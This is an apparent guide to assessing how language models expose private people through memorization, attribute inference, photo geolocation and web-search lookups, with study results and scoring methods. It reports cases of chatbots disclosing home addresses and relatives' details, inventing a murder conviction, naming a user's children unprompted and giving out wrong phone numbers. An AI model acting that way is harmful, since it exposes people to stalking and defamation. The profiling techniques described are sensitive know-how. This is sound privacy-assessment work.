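| Residence | 24 | 7 | 14 |
| Occupation | 30 | 2 | 25 |
| Date of birth | 44 | 2 | 22 |
| Phone number | 4 | 0 | 2 |

GPT-4o did best on facts that a stranger could guess from a name or from what is common. Its answers were right 50.3% of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, compared with 28.4% for those who thought it did not. It was also right for seven of the eight people who asked how many people they had killed.

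Staufer and Morehouse doubt that GPT-4o was only guessing, because it was also often right about less common traits such as blue eyes. But their tool gave the model a large hint. Commercial chatbots do not let outsiders score a sentence directly, so the tool sent the first two letters of the true answer, mixed with 20 random pairs of letters as decoys, and asked the model to complete each word. "Bl" strongly suggests "blue", and because every decoy contained at least one vowel, "bl" could only have come from the participant's own answer. The tool did adjust for what the model would say about a nameless person, but it ranked answers mainly by how often they came up. The high scores for eye colour and native language are therefore poor evidence of memory.

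The low scores are more informative, because GPT-4o did badly even with the hint. For famous people, both GPT-4o and GPT-5 reached a precision of at least 83% on dates of birth, but for 44 ordinary participants GPT-4o got only 2 right. That is still more than blind guessing would produce, though the tool often cut dates short, so a participant may have accepted a partial date as correct. Of the 30 people who tested occupation, 25 had seen theirs online or put it there, but GPT-4o named it for only two.

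GPT-4o seems able to recall little about most private individuals from a name alone. The study does not show that this holds for the most dangerous facts, because only four people tested a phone number. A model that leaked half of all phone numbers would still have a 1 in 16 chance of missing all four. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-4o with newer models, which need separate tests.

### Designing a sound test

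To test only what a model has memorized, an assessor must disable web search. A model told not to search can still do so if the search tool is connected. The assessor can run an open model on an offline computer, or use a commercial one through its API without a search tool. A test on an ordinary chatbot also requires a new account, because many chatbots save details from a user's earlier conversations, which a volunteer could mistake for something the model learned in training.

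Volunteers must agree to the developer receiving their names. The assessor should not share their true answers or put even the first letters of those answers in the prompt. It is better for the assessor to propose which facts to test than to leave the choice to volunteers, who can still veto any of them. In a separate survey by Staufer and Morehouse, people worried most about phone numbers, residence and medical conditions, but under 3% of the tool's users chose to test a phone number, and under 3% a medical condition.

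Each volunteer needs a control, an invented name that suggests the same sex, nationality and generation. If the model gives equally confident answers about the invented person, its answers about the volunteer are probably guesses based on the name. An invented name may belong to a real person, though. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study of how famous names sway models' judgements, used Wikidata to exclude the names of notable people from its controls and acknowledged that some might still match private individuals. The assessor should therefore delete the answers about controls after scoring them. Including a few celebrities with published birth dates also helps. If the model can't give even those dates correctly, the test can't detect memorized data, and a blank answer about a volunteer doesn't show that the model has memorized nothing about them.

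*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking each question in several wordings and recording the prompts, the model version and the time. Testers should count a former address as a hit, because the model may have been trained only on old pages. They should record refusals separately, since a model can refuse to give a fact that its weights contain.

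Even a careful test can't show directly where a right answer came from. Staufer and colleagues point out that the same output can result from a memorized record, an inference, a combination of indirect clues or a common guess. The best defence is to ask for facts that are hard to guess, such as a full date of birth. Staufer and colleagues put the odds of guessing one at less than 1 in 35,000.

### How far above chance is far enough

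Suppose an assessor asks a model for the birth months of 100 volunteers and it gets 14 right. With twelve equally likely months, chance alone would give about 8:

100 × 1/12 ≈ 8.3

The number of lucky hits would vary from test to test, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 1/12 × 11/12) ≈ 2.8. Fourteen is about two standard deviations above the average, and guessing would produce 14 or more hits in about 4% of such tests. That is weak evidence of memorization. An assessor who tried 20 facts with similar odds would expect nearly one result this good by luck. Twenty correct months would be much more convincing, because guessing would produce 20 or more only about once in 5,000 tests.

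Birth months are also not quite equally likely. If the model answers "July" for everyone and 14 people in the group were born in July, it scores 14 without having memorized anyone's birth month. To detect this, the assessor can shuffle the volunteers' true months many times and score the same answers against each shuffled list. A model that always answers "July" will score 14 every time, which shows that its original score did not depend on which month belonged to which person.

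Even a real excess of six hits would not identify the six people whose birthdays the model had memorized, because they would be mixed in with about eight lucky guesses. Conclusions about one person require facts that are harder to guess. If a model named the full birth date of even one of the 100 volunteers, blind luck would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce such a hit in fewer than 1 in 350 tests. But a first name can hint at a person's age, because names go in and out of fashion. If the model could work out each volunteer's birth year, guessing the day and month would produce at least one hit in about 24% of tests. The assessor should therefore look for several independent facts about the same person, such as a birth date and a former street, before concluding that the model has memorized those facts.

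### Invented facts mixed with true ones

A model that has memorized little about someone may still produce a detailed answer. *AI hallucinations* (2025), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, describes a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT what it could tell him about himself. It replied that he had murdered two of his children and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crime was invented, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. It argued that OpenAI had breached the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate.

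The true details make the false one more dangerous, because they lead readers to believe that the answer describes this man and not someone else with his name. They don't prove that ChatGPT had memorized anything about him. Most families have few children, so the number is easy to guess. The home town is better evidence, but in a single conversation it could still be a lucky guess or an inference from the surname. An assessor would need to ask again in new conversations and compare the answers with those for similar invented names.

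Precision alone is also a poor summary of such an answer. If three out of four facts are right, precision is 75% whether the fourth is a wrong eye colour or an invented murder conviction. An assessor should therefore score each claim separately and report any false accusation in full to the volunteer, however rarely it appears.

Fabricated facts are also hard to correct. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2026) gives the example of a workplace chatbot that makes up a statement about an employee. The statement may not have existed before the chatbot produced it, so the employer may have no stored record to correct or delete. When noyb complained in 2024 about a public figure's wrong birth date, OpenAI replied that it could block the data in answers to certain prompts but could not correct it.

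OpenAI later changed ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks who a person is, and according to noyb it stopped calling the Norwegian man a murderer. That helps people who use ChatGPT with search, but it does not show that the underlying model has changed. An app that uses the same model without search could still produce the story, so an assessor has to repeat the question with search switched off to check whether the risk has gone.

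## Testing what a model infers from what a person writes or posts

In attribute inference, a model infers facts about a person from whatever someone pastes into it, such as a few comments, a chat history or a holiday photograph. A model can reproduce a memorized fact only if that fact was in its training text, but attribute inference works even on people the training data never mentioned. Removing their records from the web or from the model's weights does not stop it.

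### Three clues in one comment

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, introduced the best-known example, a comment about a traffic manoeuvre. They invented it so as not to expose a real Reddit user. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, give a longer version with three clues, from which they conclude that the writer is a woman of 45 to 50 in Melbourne:

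- Her commute includes an intersection where she gets stuck waiting for a "hook turn". Drivers make a hook turn by turning right from the left-hand lane, and the manoeuvre is particularly common in Melbourne.
- She has just come back from a shop, furious at the price of "34d". This is a bra size, so the writer is probably a woman.
- She remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The series first ran in 1990 and 1991, and a pupil who was 13 to 18 in 1991 would have been 45 to 50 in 2023.

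The hook turn is strong evidence. The other two clues are weaker, since the bra could be a present and she might have watched repeats. Her estimated age also depends on when she wrote the comment. If she posted it in 2013, the same memory would suggest she was ten years younger. Even if all three conclusions are right, they fit roughly 200,000 people, so they do not identify the writer. But a redaction tool would find no name, address or number in the comment to remove.

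An assessor can find out which clue supports which conclusion by deleting the clues one at a time and asking the model again. If the model still infers "Melbourne" without the mention of the hook turn, something else in the text indicates the city.

### The Reddit experiment

Staab and colleagues ran the first large test of this ability. They collected 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users had posted between 2012 and early 2016 in 381 forums likely to reveal personal attributes, such as those about particular cities. Members of the team read the profiles and recorded up to eight attributes for each user, along with how certain they were. These readers could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models received only the comments and their dates.

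The team scored nine models on the 1,066 labels that the human readers had been at least "quite certain" about. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, matched 85.5% of them with its first guess and 95.2% with one of its first three guesses.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4's first guess matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
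| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age, within five years | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income band | 40 | 62.5% |

Memorization does not seem to explain these results. When the team gave most of the models the first part of each of 720 comments and asked for the rest, the models reproduced only things like well-known jokes and common web addresses.

GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, while the human readers took 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. Staab and colleagues therefore describe the model as 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster. The speed figure compares one person with eight copies of GPT-4 running at once. A single copy would be about 30 times faster than a person, which is still fast enough to make profiling thousands of strangers practical.

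The 85.5% is GPT-4's accuracy on 1,066 labels, not the share of people whose attributes it can infer. Those labels cover only about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for 520 users and eight attributes. They were limited to attributes that a careful human reader had already worked out from posts in forums chosen for being revealing. The experiment did not measure how often GPT-4 would have been right, or confidently wrong, about the rest.

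The labels were also guesses, because no Reddit user confirmed them. Two readers labelled the same quarter of the data and agreed on 222 of the 246 attributes they were both fairly certain about. GPT-4's answers matched 92.7% of those 222, so some of its apparent errors probably came from doubtful labels. Wrong answers that were marked correct are harder to detect. If a reader labels someone who posts about make-up as a woman and the model gives the same answer, the model scores a point even when the poster is a man.

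### When 79% accuracy is worth nothing

Checking a model's guesses against people's own descriptions of themselves avoids doubtful labels, but the results can still mislead if most people share the same answer. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had described themselves in a survey. As a side test, they asked three models to infer each author's characteristics from the text of a post. Claude gave the right race for 79% of the posts it answered.

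That sounds impressive until one learns that 78.7% of the authors were White. The calculation for a typical 1,000 posts looks like this:

| Author's race | Posts | Claude's recall | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 787 | 96% | 756 |
| Black | 86 | 17% | 15 |
| Hispanic | 52 | 22% | 11 |
| Mixed, Asian or other | 75 | 0–3% | 0–2 |
| Total | 1,000 | | about 783 |

Someone who answered "White" every time without reading a post would get 787 right. A study that reports accuracy should therefore also report the score for always giving the most common answer and the recall for each group.

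Pagan and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of real inference here. That is fair for the overall score, which is no better than guessing, but the recall figures suggest a weak signal. Claude labeled 17% of Black authors' posts as written by a Black person. It gave a wrong race for only 4% of White authors' posts, so it can have labeled at most 4% of them that way. The overall score may therefore offer Black authors little reassurance.

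Claude did a little better than always guessing the most common answer on gender (69% against 54%) and ideology (35% against 31%), but it did no better on the other six attributes. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini declined to answer for at least three-quarters of the posts, which left too few answers to judge them fairly.

These results look far worse than GPT-4's on Reddit, even though the models are newer. One reason is that a single tweet, averaging 92 characters, contains much less information than a whole profile. The other is that Pagan and colleagues scored the models on everyone, including people whose posts contained no clue. More text helps a great deal. Staab and colleagues also gave GPT-4 100 tweets from each of 1,900 people and had it infer their sex. About half were women, so always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%, while GPT-4 scored 90.2%.

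### People who do not fit the stereotype

Chat histories contain much more text than tweets. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had also stated their age, gender and country. They removed messages in which users described themselves, such as "as a single mother", and had the open model Llama 3.3 infer the three attributes from what was left. Their published recall figures work out as follows:

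| Attribute | Llama 3.3 right | Always giving the commonest answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket | 52% | 40% |

The gain on gender looks larger in weighted F1, the 
score the paper reports, which combines precision and recall. The model scores 0.76 against a baseline of 0.52, which is low because always answering "male" scores zero on women. Obvious clues may partly explain the result for country. According to the methods section, the software that detected place names only counted them, so town names may have stayed in the text, and Portuguese made many Brazilians easy to identify.

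The errors were uneven across groups. Llama classified 165 of the 360 women as men, assigned a quarter of the Nigerians and almost half of the Pakistanis to the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in that age group. Its explanations linked technical subjects with men, technical skill with Western countries, fluent English with Americans, and current interests with young people. A model's explanation doesn't always show what produced its answer, but these explanations were consistent with the errors. *DAIQ* (2025) found similar defaults when models inferred demographics from people's questions. The models classified almost everyone as living in a city, often inferred a high level of education, and rarely answered "Black".

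A model that relies on stereotypes may therefore profile a fifty-year-old woman who works as a programmer in Lagos as a young American man. The error makes her harder to find, but an advertiser or employer who buys the profile will still act on it. It also doesn't show that her messages are safe, because a better model, or a person who knows Lagos, could read them correctly.

### Scoring answers and confidence

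Volunteers should write down their true answers before the test. Testers should count close guesses separately from right and wrong ones, because a model that answers "nurse" for a midwife has exposed nearly as much as one that answers correctly. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) found that most errors about occupation and interests were confusions between neighbouring categories.

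The basis for a model's answer matters as well as its accuracy. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) sorts models' claims about users into four classes: grounded in what the user said, reasonably inferred, stereotyped and fabricated. The same classes work for an exposure test. If a model says that a volunteer is a man because he asked about Linux, the answer may be correct, but it reflects the model's assumptions more than the content of his posts.

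Attributes also need separate scores because newer models still infer some better than others. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), 67% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's inferences about where users lived received high scores, compared with 45% of those about their families.

The assessor should also ask for a confidence level with each guess, to check the model's calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the guesses it makes with 90% confidence are right. If only 35 of 50 such guesses are right, the success rate is 70%, and anyone who relies on them will be wrong three times as often as they expect. Good calibration makes a profiler more dangerous to the people whose details it guesses correctly, because the user can tell which guesses to pursue.

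### Locating photographs

Models that accept images can use buildings, plants, signs and road markings to infer where someone took a picture. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 500 photographs they had taken in California, including selfies and pictures of homes. They counted a guess as precise if it fell within 564 metres of the correct spot, the limit for precise location in California's privacy law. Reasoning models precisely located an average of 11.6% of photographs with one guess and 15.0% with three, about twice the rate of 268 people without special training. GPT-5 reached 22.0% with three guesses.

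A circle of that radius covers one square kilometre, which can hold thousands of homes in a city. These guesses therefore narrow the location to a neighbourhood, and someone would need another clue to find the exact address. Photographs taken in or around a home were also harder to place than selfies in public. With one guess, precise accuracy was 11 percentage points lower for pictures of homes without people in them.

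The mean error can badly misrepresent the risk. In *Not Where You Think* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash, using a purpose-built method, placed 25.7% of images within 1 kilometre of their true location and 58.5% within 25 kilometres. Its median error was 9 kilometres, but a few guesses on the wrong continent raised its mean error to 521 kilometres. An assessor should report the share of images placed within a stated distance and compare it with the result of a simple guess, such as the centre of the volunteer's nearest large city.

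Results also depend on the choice of images. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) found that 25 models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts. Testing only street scenes would have understated the risk.

Standard tests have also made specialised location tools look better than they are. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in four of five common benchmarks, 56% to 98% of the test images came from photographers whose other pictures were in the tools' reference data. A tool could therefore succeed by matching a photographer's camera and habits without recognising the place. When no photographer appeared in both the test images and the reference data, PLONK, the leading specialised tool on one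 benchmark, identified the right country for 47% of images, down from 73%. The general-purpose models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, which use no such reference data, moved into first and second place.

Private individuals are more exposed now that anyone can use the strongest tools for working out where a photograph was taken. Someone who has posted many pictures with their locations may also be helping a specialised tool to locate the next one. Before testing a volunteer's photographs, the assessor should delete any coordinates that the phone stored in the files. Otherwise the test will measure whether the tool can read those coordinates, not whether it can infer the location from the picture.

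### How well people predict the inference

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested whether people can tell which posts reveal personal information. The 240 participants, all adults in the United States, each read four invented comments. Each comment allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes, and participants rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute.

On average, participants spotted 48% of the attributes, compared with 40% for random answers. They noticed location about two-thirds of the time but occupation only 21% of the time, and they raised many false alarms. Only 8% spotted all four attributes and 14% spotted none. People who used chatbots every day did no better than others. The participants knew that the study was about privacy, so people who post without thinking about privacy may notice even less. A volunteer asked to pick out the risky posts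 will therefore miss many of them, so an assessor should test the whole collection.

### Rewriting text to hide an attribute

Automatic redaction gives only partial protection. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial Microsoft tool that blanked out places, ages, dates, organisations and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Redaction worked best where the user had almost stated the attribute, cutting accuracy from 85.0% to 43.9%. Where the model had to reason, accuracy fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%, because slang and local habits stayed in the text.

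Software that checks for leftover demographic clues misses some too. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), an automatic filter passed 120 social media posts as free of such clues, but human readers could still infer the writer's gender in 18% of them and marital status in 18%. They could almost never infer income or politics.

Wang and colleagues also had their participants rewrite the comments. They told each person which attribute to hide, then tested whether a model could still infer it. Participants hid the attribute 28% of the time, and ChatGPT, given the same information, hid it 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details in text, found some in 78% of the comments. In those comments, it hid the attribute 24% of the time when it replaced the details with placeholders and 12% when it used broader terms. In ordinary life nobody tells writers which attribute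 their text reveals, so they would probably succeed less than 28% of the time.

The researchers examined 124 of the participants' rewrites to see what had worked. Some people combined several methods.

| Method | Rewrites | Blocked the inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrasing | 74 | 27 |
| Deleting words | 41 | 26 |
| Using a more general term | 24 | 16 |
| Adding ambiguity | 14 | 10 |
| Adding false or irrelevant detail | 12 | 7 |

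The sample was deliberately chosen to include similar numbers of successes and failures, so the table can rank the methods but exaggerates how often each one works. Paraphrasing was the most popular method but the least effective, because it usually left the clue in place. One participant hid a business degree by changing "MBA" to "my degree". Another deleted a nearby word about careers but kept "MBA", which did not hide the degree.

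Many texts contain more than one clue. When ChatGPT tried to disguise a comment about a haunted palace in Munich, it removed the palace's name but kept the references to an executed monarch and ornate halls. The model still inferred Munich. A participant succeeded by changing the monarch to a man, leaving out the ornate decoration and calling the palace a local ghost story spot.

Such changes lose some meaning. Wang and colleagues measured the loss with BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word for similarity of meaning and gives identical texts a score of 1. Most rewrites scored above 0.9, though successful ones scored lower than failed ones, and people's rewrites scored lower than the tools'. The researchers conclude that a writer can often remove the risk with little loss of meaning. That conclusion seems too generous, because even unrelated sentences can score above 0.8 on this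 measure. One successful rewrite replaced a complaint that every hidden spot downtown was already on Instagram with "People on social media know a lot of places". It hid the writer's age but lost the point of the comment.

A successful rewrite protects the writer only if no other post contains the same clue. After the edit, the assessor should therefore rerun the test on all the volunteer's posts with the strongest model available, and again when a stronger one comes out.

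## Checking what chatbots with web search disclose, and when they refuse

A chatbot with web search can give anyone who asks an address that a people-search site already displays, even if the person who lives there has rewritten their old posts. Developers try to prevent this, with mixed success, and their precautions sometimes block people who have a good reason to ask.

### Where a disclosure can stop

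Suppose a stranger asks a chatbot where Marta Lind lives. Four things can keep her address from reaching the stranger:

1. The model refuses at once. After pretraining, developers train a model further so that it declines some kinds of request. Anthropic's *Model training notice* lists individual privacy among the values that its model Claude may need to weigh.
2. The search fails. The site may have deleted Marta's page or blocked the chatbot, or the search engine may rank the page too low. By this point the search engine has already received her name.
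3. The model finds the address but leaves it out of the answer.
4. A filter steps in. This is a separate program that checks the user's request or the model's draft answer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions "real-time safeguards" that may block or limit some outputs.

The stranger gets no address in any of these cases, but some protections are more fragile than others. A failed search protects Marta only until another site copies her record. A filter in a company's own app may be missing from other apps that use the same model. A model trained to refuse tends to do so in any app, but the same request may succeed on another day, and any memorized address is still in the weights.

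An assessor can often tell these cases apart by checking which pages the chatbot lists as sources, then repeating the request with search switched off and through the developer's API. Even so, an assessor can still easily credit the wrong safeguard. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) describes asking five chatbots for his own contact details. Perplexity showed a notice that the email address was protected, which he took for censorship by the chatbot. But a common website security service shows the same notice to programs that scrape a page, so the website may have hidden the address before Perplexity read it.

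### Grok's answers about 33 private individuals

In December 2025 the technology site Futurism tested xAI's chatbot Grok on the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* reports that the free web version gave a correct, current home address for ten of them in reply to very simple requests. It gave a former address for seven others and a workplace for four. In a dozen cases it returned details of other people, often as a list of similar names with an offer to narrow the search. It refused outright only once.

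Grok often added facts that the reporters had not requested, such as phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives. In one case the relatives included several of the person's children. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, an article for the privacy group EPIC, points out that Futurism's screenshots show a data broker cited as the source of at least some of the addresses. Grok therefore seems to have looked them up, which fits the evidence that models memorize little about most private individuals. Dupré acknowledges that the information was already online, but argues that people-search sites are crowded and hard to use, while Grok quickly checked their data against social media, workplace websites and school records.

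ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude refused similarly simple requests, citing privacy. Dupré does not report how many names the reporters tried on each of them, so readers cannot compare their refusal rates with Grok's. She also does not say how the reporters checked the addresses or whether the 33 people had agreed to the test. xAI did not respond to Futurism's request for comment.

Press coverage can make Futurism's one test look like several. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals*, an entry in its database of AI incidents, links to five Spanish-language reports published between 5 and 8 December, which appear to repeat Futurism's findings. Software wrote the entry's summary.

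### Wrong numbers and the wrong person

In May 2026 Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. Novak recounts one of her cases, in which a software developer in Israel began receiving customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. Guo also covered research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva on using chatbots to find personal information. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) describes that work as still in progress.

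The problem continued into the autumn. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a Spanish engineer who received at least eight messages or calls between August and October from people trying to reach businesses, including an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop and a restaurant. The pharmacy's customer sent him a screenshot of Google's Gemini Flash giving his number as the pharmacy's. Where he could confirm the source of the number, it was mostly Gemini Flash, and once ChatGPT.

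As the messages became more frequent, the engineer began to doubt that the models were making the number up. His doubt seems justified, because two companies' models are unlikely to invent the same number by chance. They more likely drew on a shared source, such as a web page that used his number as a placeholder. The error also exposed the people who wrote to him. One woman who meant to contact a clinic sent him her name, her photograph and a question about an intimate medical treatment.

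A test that used only questions about named volunteers would have missed the engineer's problem, because nobody had asked a chatbot about him. A volunteer who gets misdirected calls should ask the callers for screenshots, which can show which model gave out the number.

Web search can stop a chatbot from inventing a crime, but it can also lead the chatbot to attribute a real crime to the wrong person by bringing together pages about different people. ChatGPT, which had no such pages to draw on, invented the murders it attributed to the Norwegian man in noyb's complaint. Fabbretti (2026) reports in *La IA de Google acusó a un médico de un delito* that Google's AI Mode, which writes answers to searches, attributed another person's serious offence to a German doctor. A court held Google responsible, in the second German ruling to treat such answers as Google's own statements.

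The doctor learned of the accusation from a colleague, who said it appeared when someone searched for his name with certain other words. An assessor should therefore try a volunteer's name both alone and with their occupation, employer and town.

### Later tests of other chatbots

In January 2026 Sherman asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI for someone's home address without naming anyone, and all four refused. This is weak evidence that they protect private individuals, because without a name they had no address to disclose. Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else to find addresses. Gemini named specific people-search sites, while ChatGPT at first described only types of source. He acknowledges that an ordinary search engine would reveal the same sites, but argues that every step a chatbot saves makes things easier for a violent person.

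In May 2026, Novak tested chatbots on his own contact details and got nearly the opposite of Futurism's result. ChatGPT gave him a former phone number and a former home address of his, apparently from a records request he had sent to a US government agency in 2016. When he asked for another number, it gave him the number of someone with the same name. Grok refused despite repeated pleas, and identified him as the person whose number he wanted. Claude and Gemini also refused. Perplexity withheld the phone number but gave his username on the messaging app Signal.

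| Chatbot | Futurism, December 2025: private people's home addresses | Sherman, January 2026: an unnamed person's address | Novak, May 2026: his own phone number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok | Refused 1 of 33 | Not tested | Refused |
| ChatGPT | Refused | Refused | Gave an old number |
| Gemini | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Claude | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Meta AI | Not reported | Refused | Not tested |

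Novak tested only one name, and as a journalist he is more of a public figure than Marta, so his result doesn't show that xAI has fixed Grok or that ChatGPT usually gives out phone numbers. The companies may have changed their models between the tests, or the chatbots may treat phone numbers differently from addresses. An assessor can't use these results to decide which chatbots to leave out of a test.

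### Questions that the chatbot suggests

A chatbot can also disclose personal details in response to a question it suggested itself. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook* (Dupré, 2026) describes a mother who posted a video of herself singing with one of her two young daughters. She did not name the girl, and said she had never published her children's names on the account. On Facebook, Meta AI suggested a question about who the child was.

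When the mother clicked on the suggested question, the answer named both daughters. Meta AI seems to have combined her page with years of posts by relatives. It then suggested more questions, including one about the girls' ages, which it answered from birthday posts and birth announcements. One of its sources was a grandmother's post about a newborn.

The mother was careful about her own posts, but this did not protect her daughters because her relatives had supplied the missing facts. Meta AI had refused Sherman's request eight months earlier, but a refusal designed for suspicious requests is little help when the product itself suggests the question. The mother was using her own account, which may have had access to relatives' posts that a stranger could not see. An assessor should repeat such a test from an account with no connection to the family and record the suggested questions as well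 as the answers.

### What developers say their models should do

OpenAI has the clearest rule. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to withhold people's private or sensitive details, even when they are already on the web. What counts as private depends partly on context. For example, a model should give out a public official's office number but not their personal number. By this standard, ChatGPT should not have given Novak his old home address and phone number, even though both were in an online document.

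The same document treats needless refusals as violations, such as refusing to give a mayor's office number or list estate agents in a town. In another example, a user who wants to propose a business partnership asks for the home addresses, phone numbers and credit card details of a company's employees. The model should withhold the private details but suggest another way to approach the company. OpenAI marks a reply as wrong if it only refuses or if it starts planning how to collect the data.

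Anthropic's policy depends more on the user's purpose. It prohibits users from compiling dossiers, or unmasking or locating people, to "harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". It also bans building profiles for sale or disclosure without the person's agreement, but only where this furthers another prohibited use. Someone who profiles a neighbour out of curiosity might therefore break neither rule, though a separate clause forbids gathering non-public contact details without permission.

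Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives Claude considerations to weigh instead of a fixed rule about addresses. They include how likely and severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, and whether the information is freely available. Anthropic also warns that an unhelpful answer is never "an automatically safe choice". In the web version, it mentions "personal information lookup" among requests that may carry legal risks.

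xAI's rules had an obvious gap at the time of Futurism's test. Its terms of service prohibited "violating a person's privacy", and its model card, a document describing the model and its safeguards, promised filters against harmful requests. But Dupré found that the card did not specifically list stalking or requests for personal information among those requests. xAI therefore prohibited users from invading people's privacy without promising that Grok would refuse to help them do it.

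Gemini replied to Sherman that it could not provide or search for private individuals' home addresses, and that protecting privacy was "a core priority". Meta AI replied only that it could not help, and offered to change the subject. These replies are model output, not commitments by Google or Meta, and Meta AI's later answers about the two girls show why the difference matters. An assessor should judge a chatbot against its developer's published policy and keep a dated copy, because developers revise their policies.

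### The same question from different people

The person who asks for Marta's address may be a stalker, an old friend, a process server (someone who delivers court papers) or Marta herself, checking how exposed she is. They may all type the same words, and the chatbot usually can't verify which of them is asking.

Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to the whole group. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would do harm, while others are fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little damage.

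An invented calculation shows how this might work for a home address. Suppose one sender in 1,000 is a stalker, and an answer saves each of the other 999 ten minutes. Suppose also that half of the stalkers would have found the address anyway, and that one in ten of the rest would use it to attack someone. Answering every request would then cause one attack for every 20,000 requests:

1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20,000

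In return, the other users would save about 20 weeks in total. Few people would accept that trade, and it would still be a bad one if the attacks were ten times rarer.

Refusal does most honest users little harm, because they have other options. An old friend can send Marta a message through a social network or a mutual acquaintance, and a process server can use court records and professional databases. A chatbot can suggest these options when it refuses, as OpenAI asks in its rules.

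Marta's own request is harder. She already knows her address and wants to find the pages that show it, but a list of those pages would also give a stalker her address. General advice on removing personal data seems safer, but it has to name the people-search sites that Sherman criticised Gemini for naming. I think naming them is justified in an answer about removal, because it helps Marta and tells a stalker little that a search engine would not show.

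People often object to chatbots refusing to give out an address because it is already public. Novak recalls that phone books once listed almost everyone's number and address, and that people considered this normal. But a phone book covered one city and did not include a person's relatives, former homes and employer, as Grok did. OpenAI's rule does not accept public availability as a reason to disclose an address, while Anthropic's constitution treats free availability as one factor among several.

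Under Anthropic's constitution, a user who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for any harm. That may be a fair way to divide the blame, but it does not protect Marta, so an assessor who measures exposure should count a disclosure even when the tester gave a false reason for asking.

### Scoring a test

A fair test needs requests that the chatbot should refuse, such as those for volunteers' home addresses, and requests that it should answer, such as those for a town hall's phone number. Without the second group, a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. The assessor can then record five results:

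- Disclosure is the share of requests for private details that produce a real detail about the volunteer. The assessor should note any unrequested facts, and count separately the answers that only name a site where the detail appears.
- Correctness is the share of the returned details that are right. Former addresses need their own count, because they are true but out of date.
- The wrong-person rate is the share of answers that contain someone else's details. The assessor should delete those details without looking into them.
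- The needless-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the chatbot turns down.
- Consistency is how often the chatbot does the same thing when the assessor repeats a request in a new conversation.

Futurism's figures for Grok fill in only part of such a score sheet:

| Result | Names | Share of 33 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current home address | 10 | 30% |
| Former address | 7 | 21% |
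| Workplace | 4 | 12% |
| Any of these three | 21 | 64% |
| Details of other people | about 12 | about 36% |
| Flat refusal | 1 | 3% |
| Needless refusals | Not tested | |
| Consistency | Not reported | |

The separate categories add up to 34, one more than the number of names. Either "a dozen" means eleven or one name falls into two categories. An overlap is plausible because one of Grok's lists of similar names included the current address of the person the reporters were looking for.

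The 30% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 33 names. If those names were a random sample of private individuals, the true rate could be from about 17% to 47%. Dupré does not explain how the reporters chose the names, so even that range may be too narrow.

Precision was also low. If a stalker had treated every home address that Grok returned as the target's current one, and each of the dozen wrong-person answers counted as one wrong address, the share of correct addresses would have been:

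10 / (10 + 7 + 12) ≈ 34%

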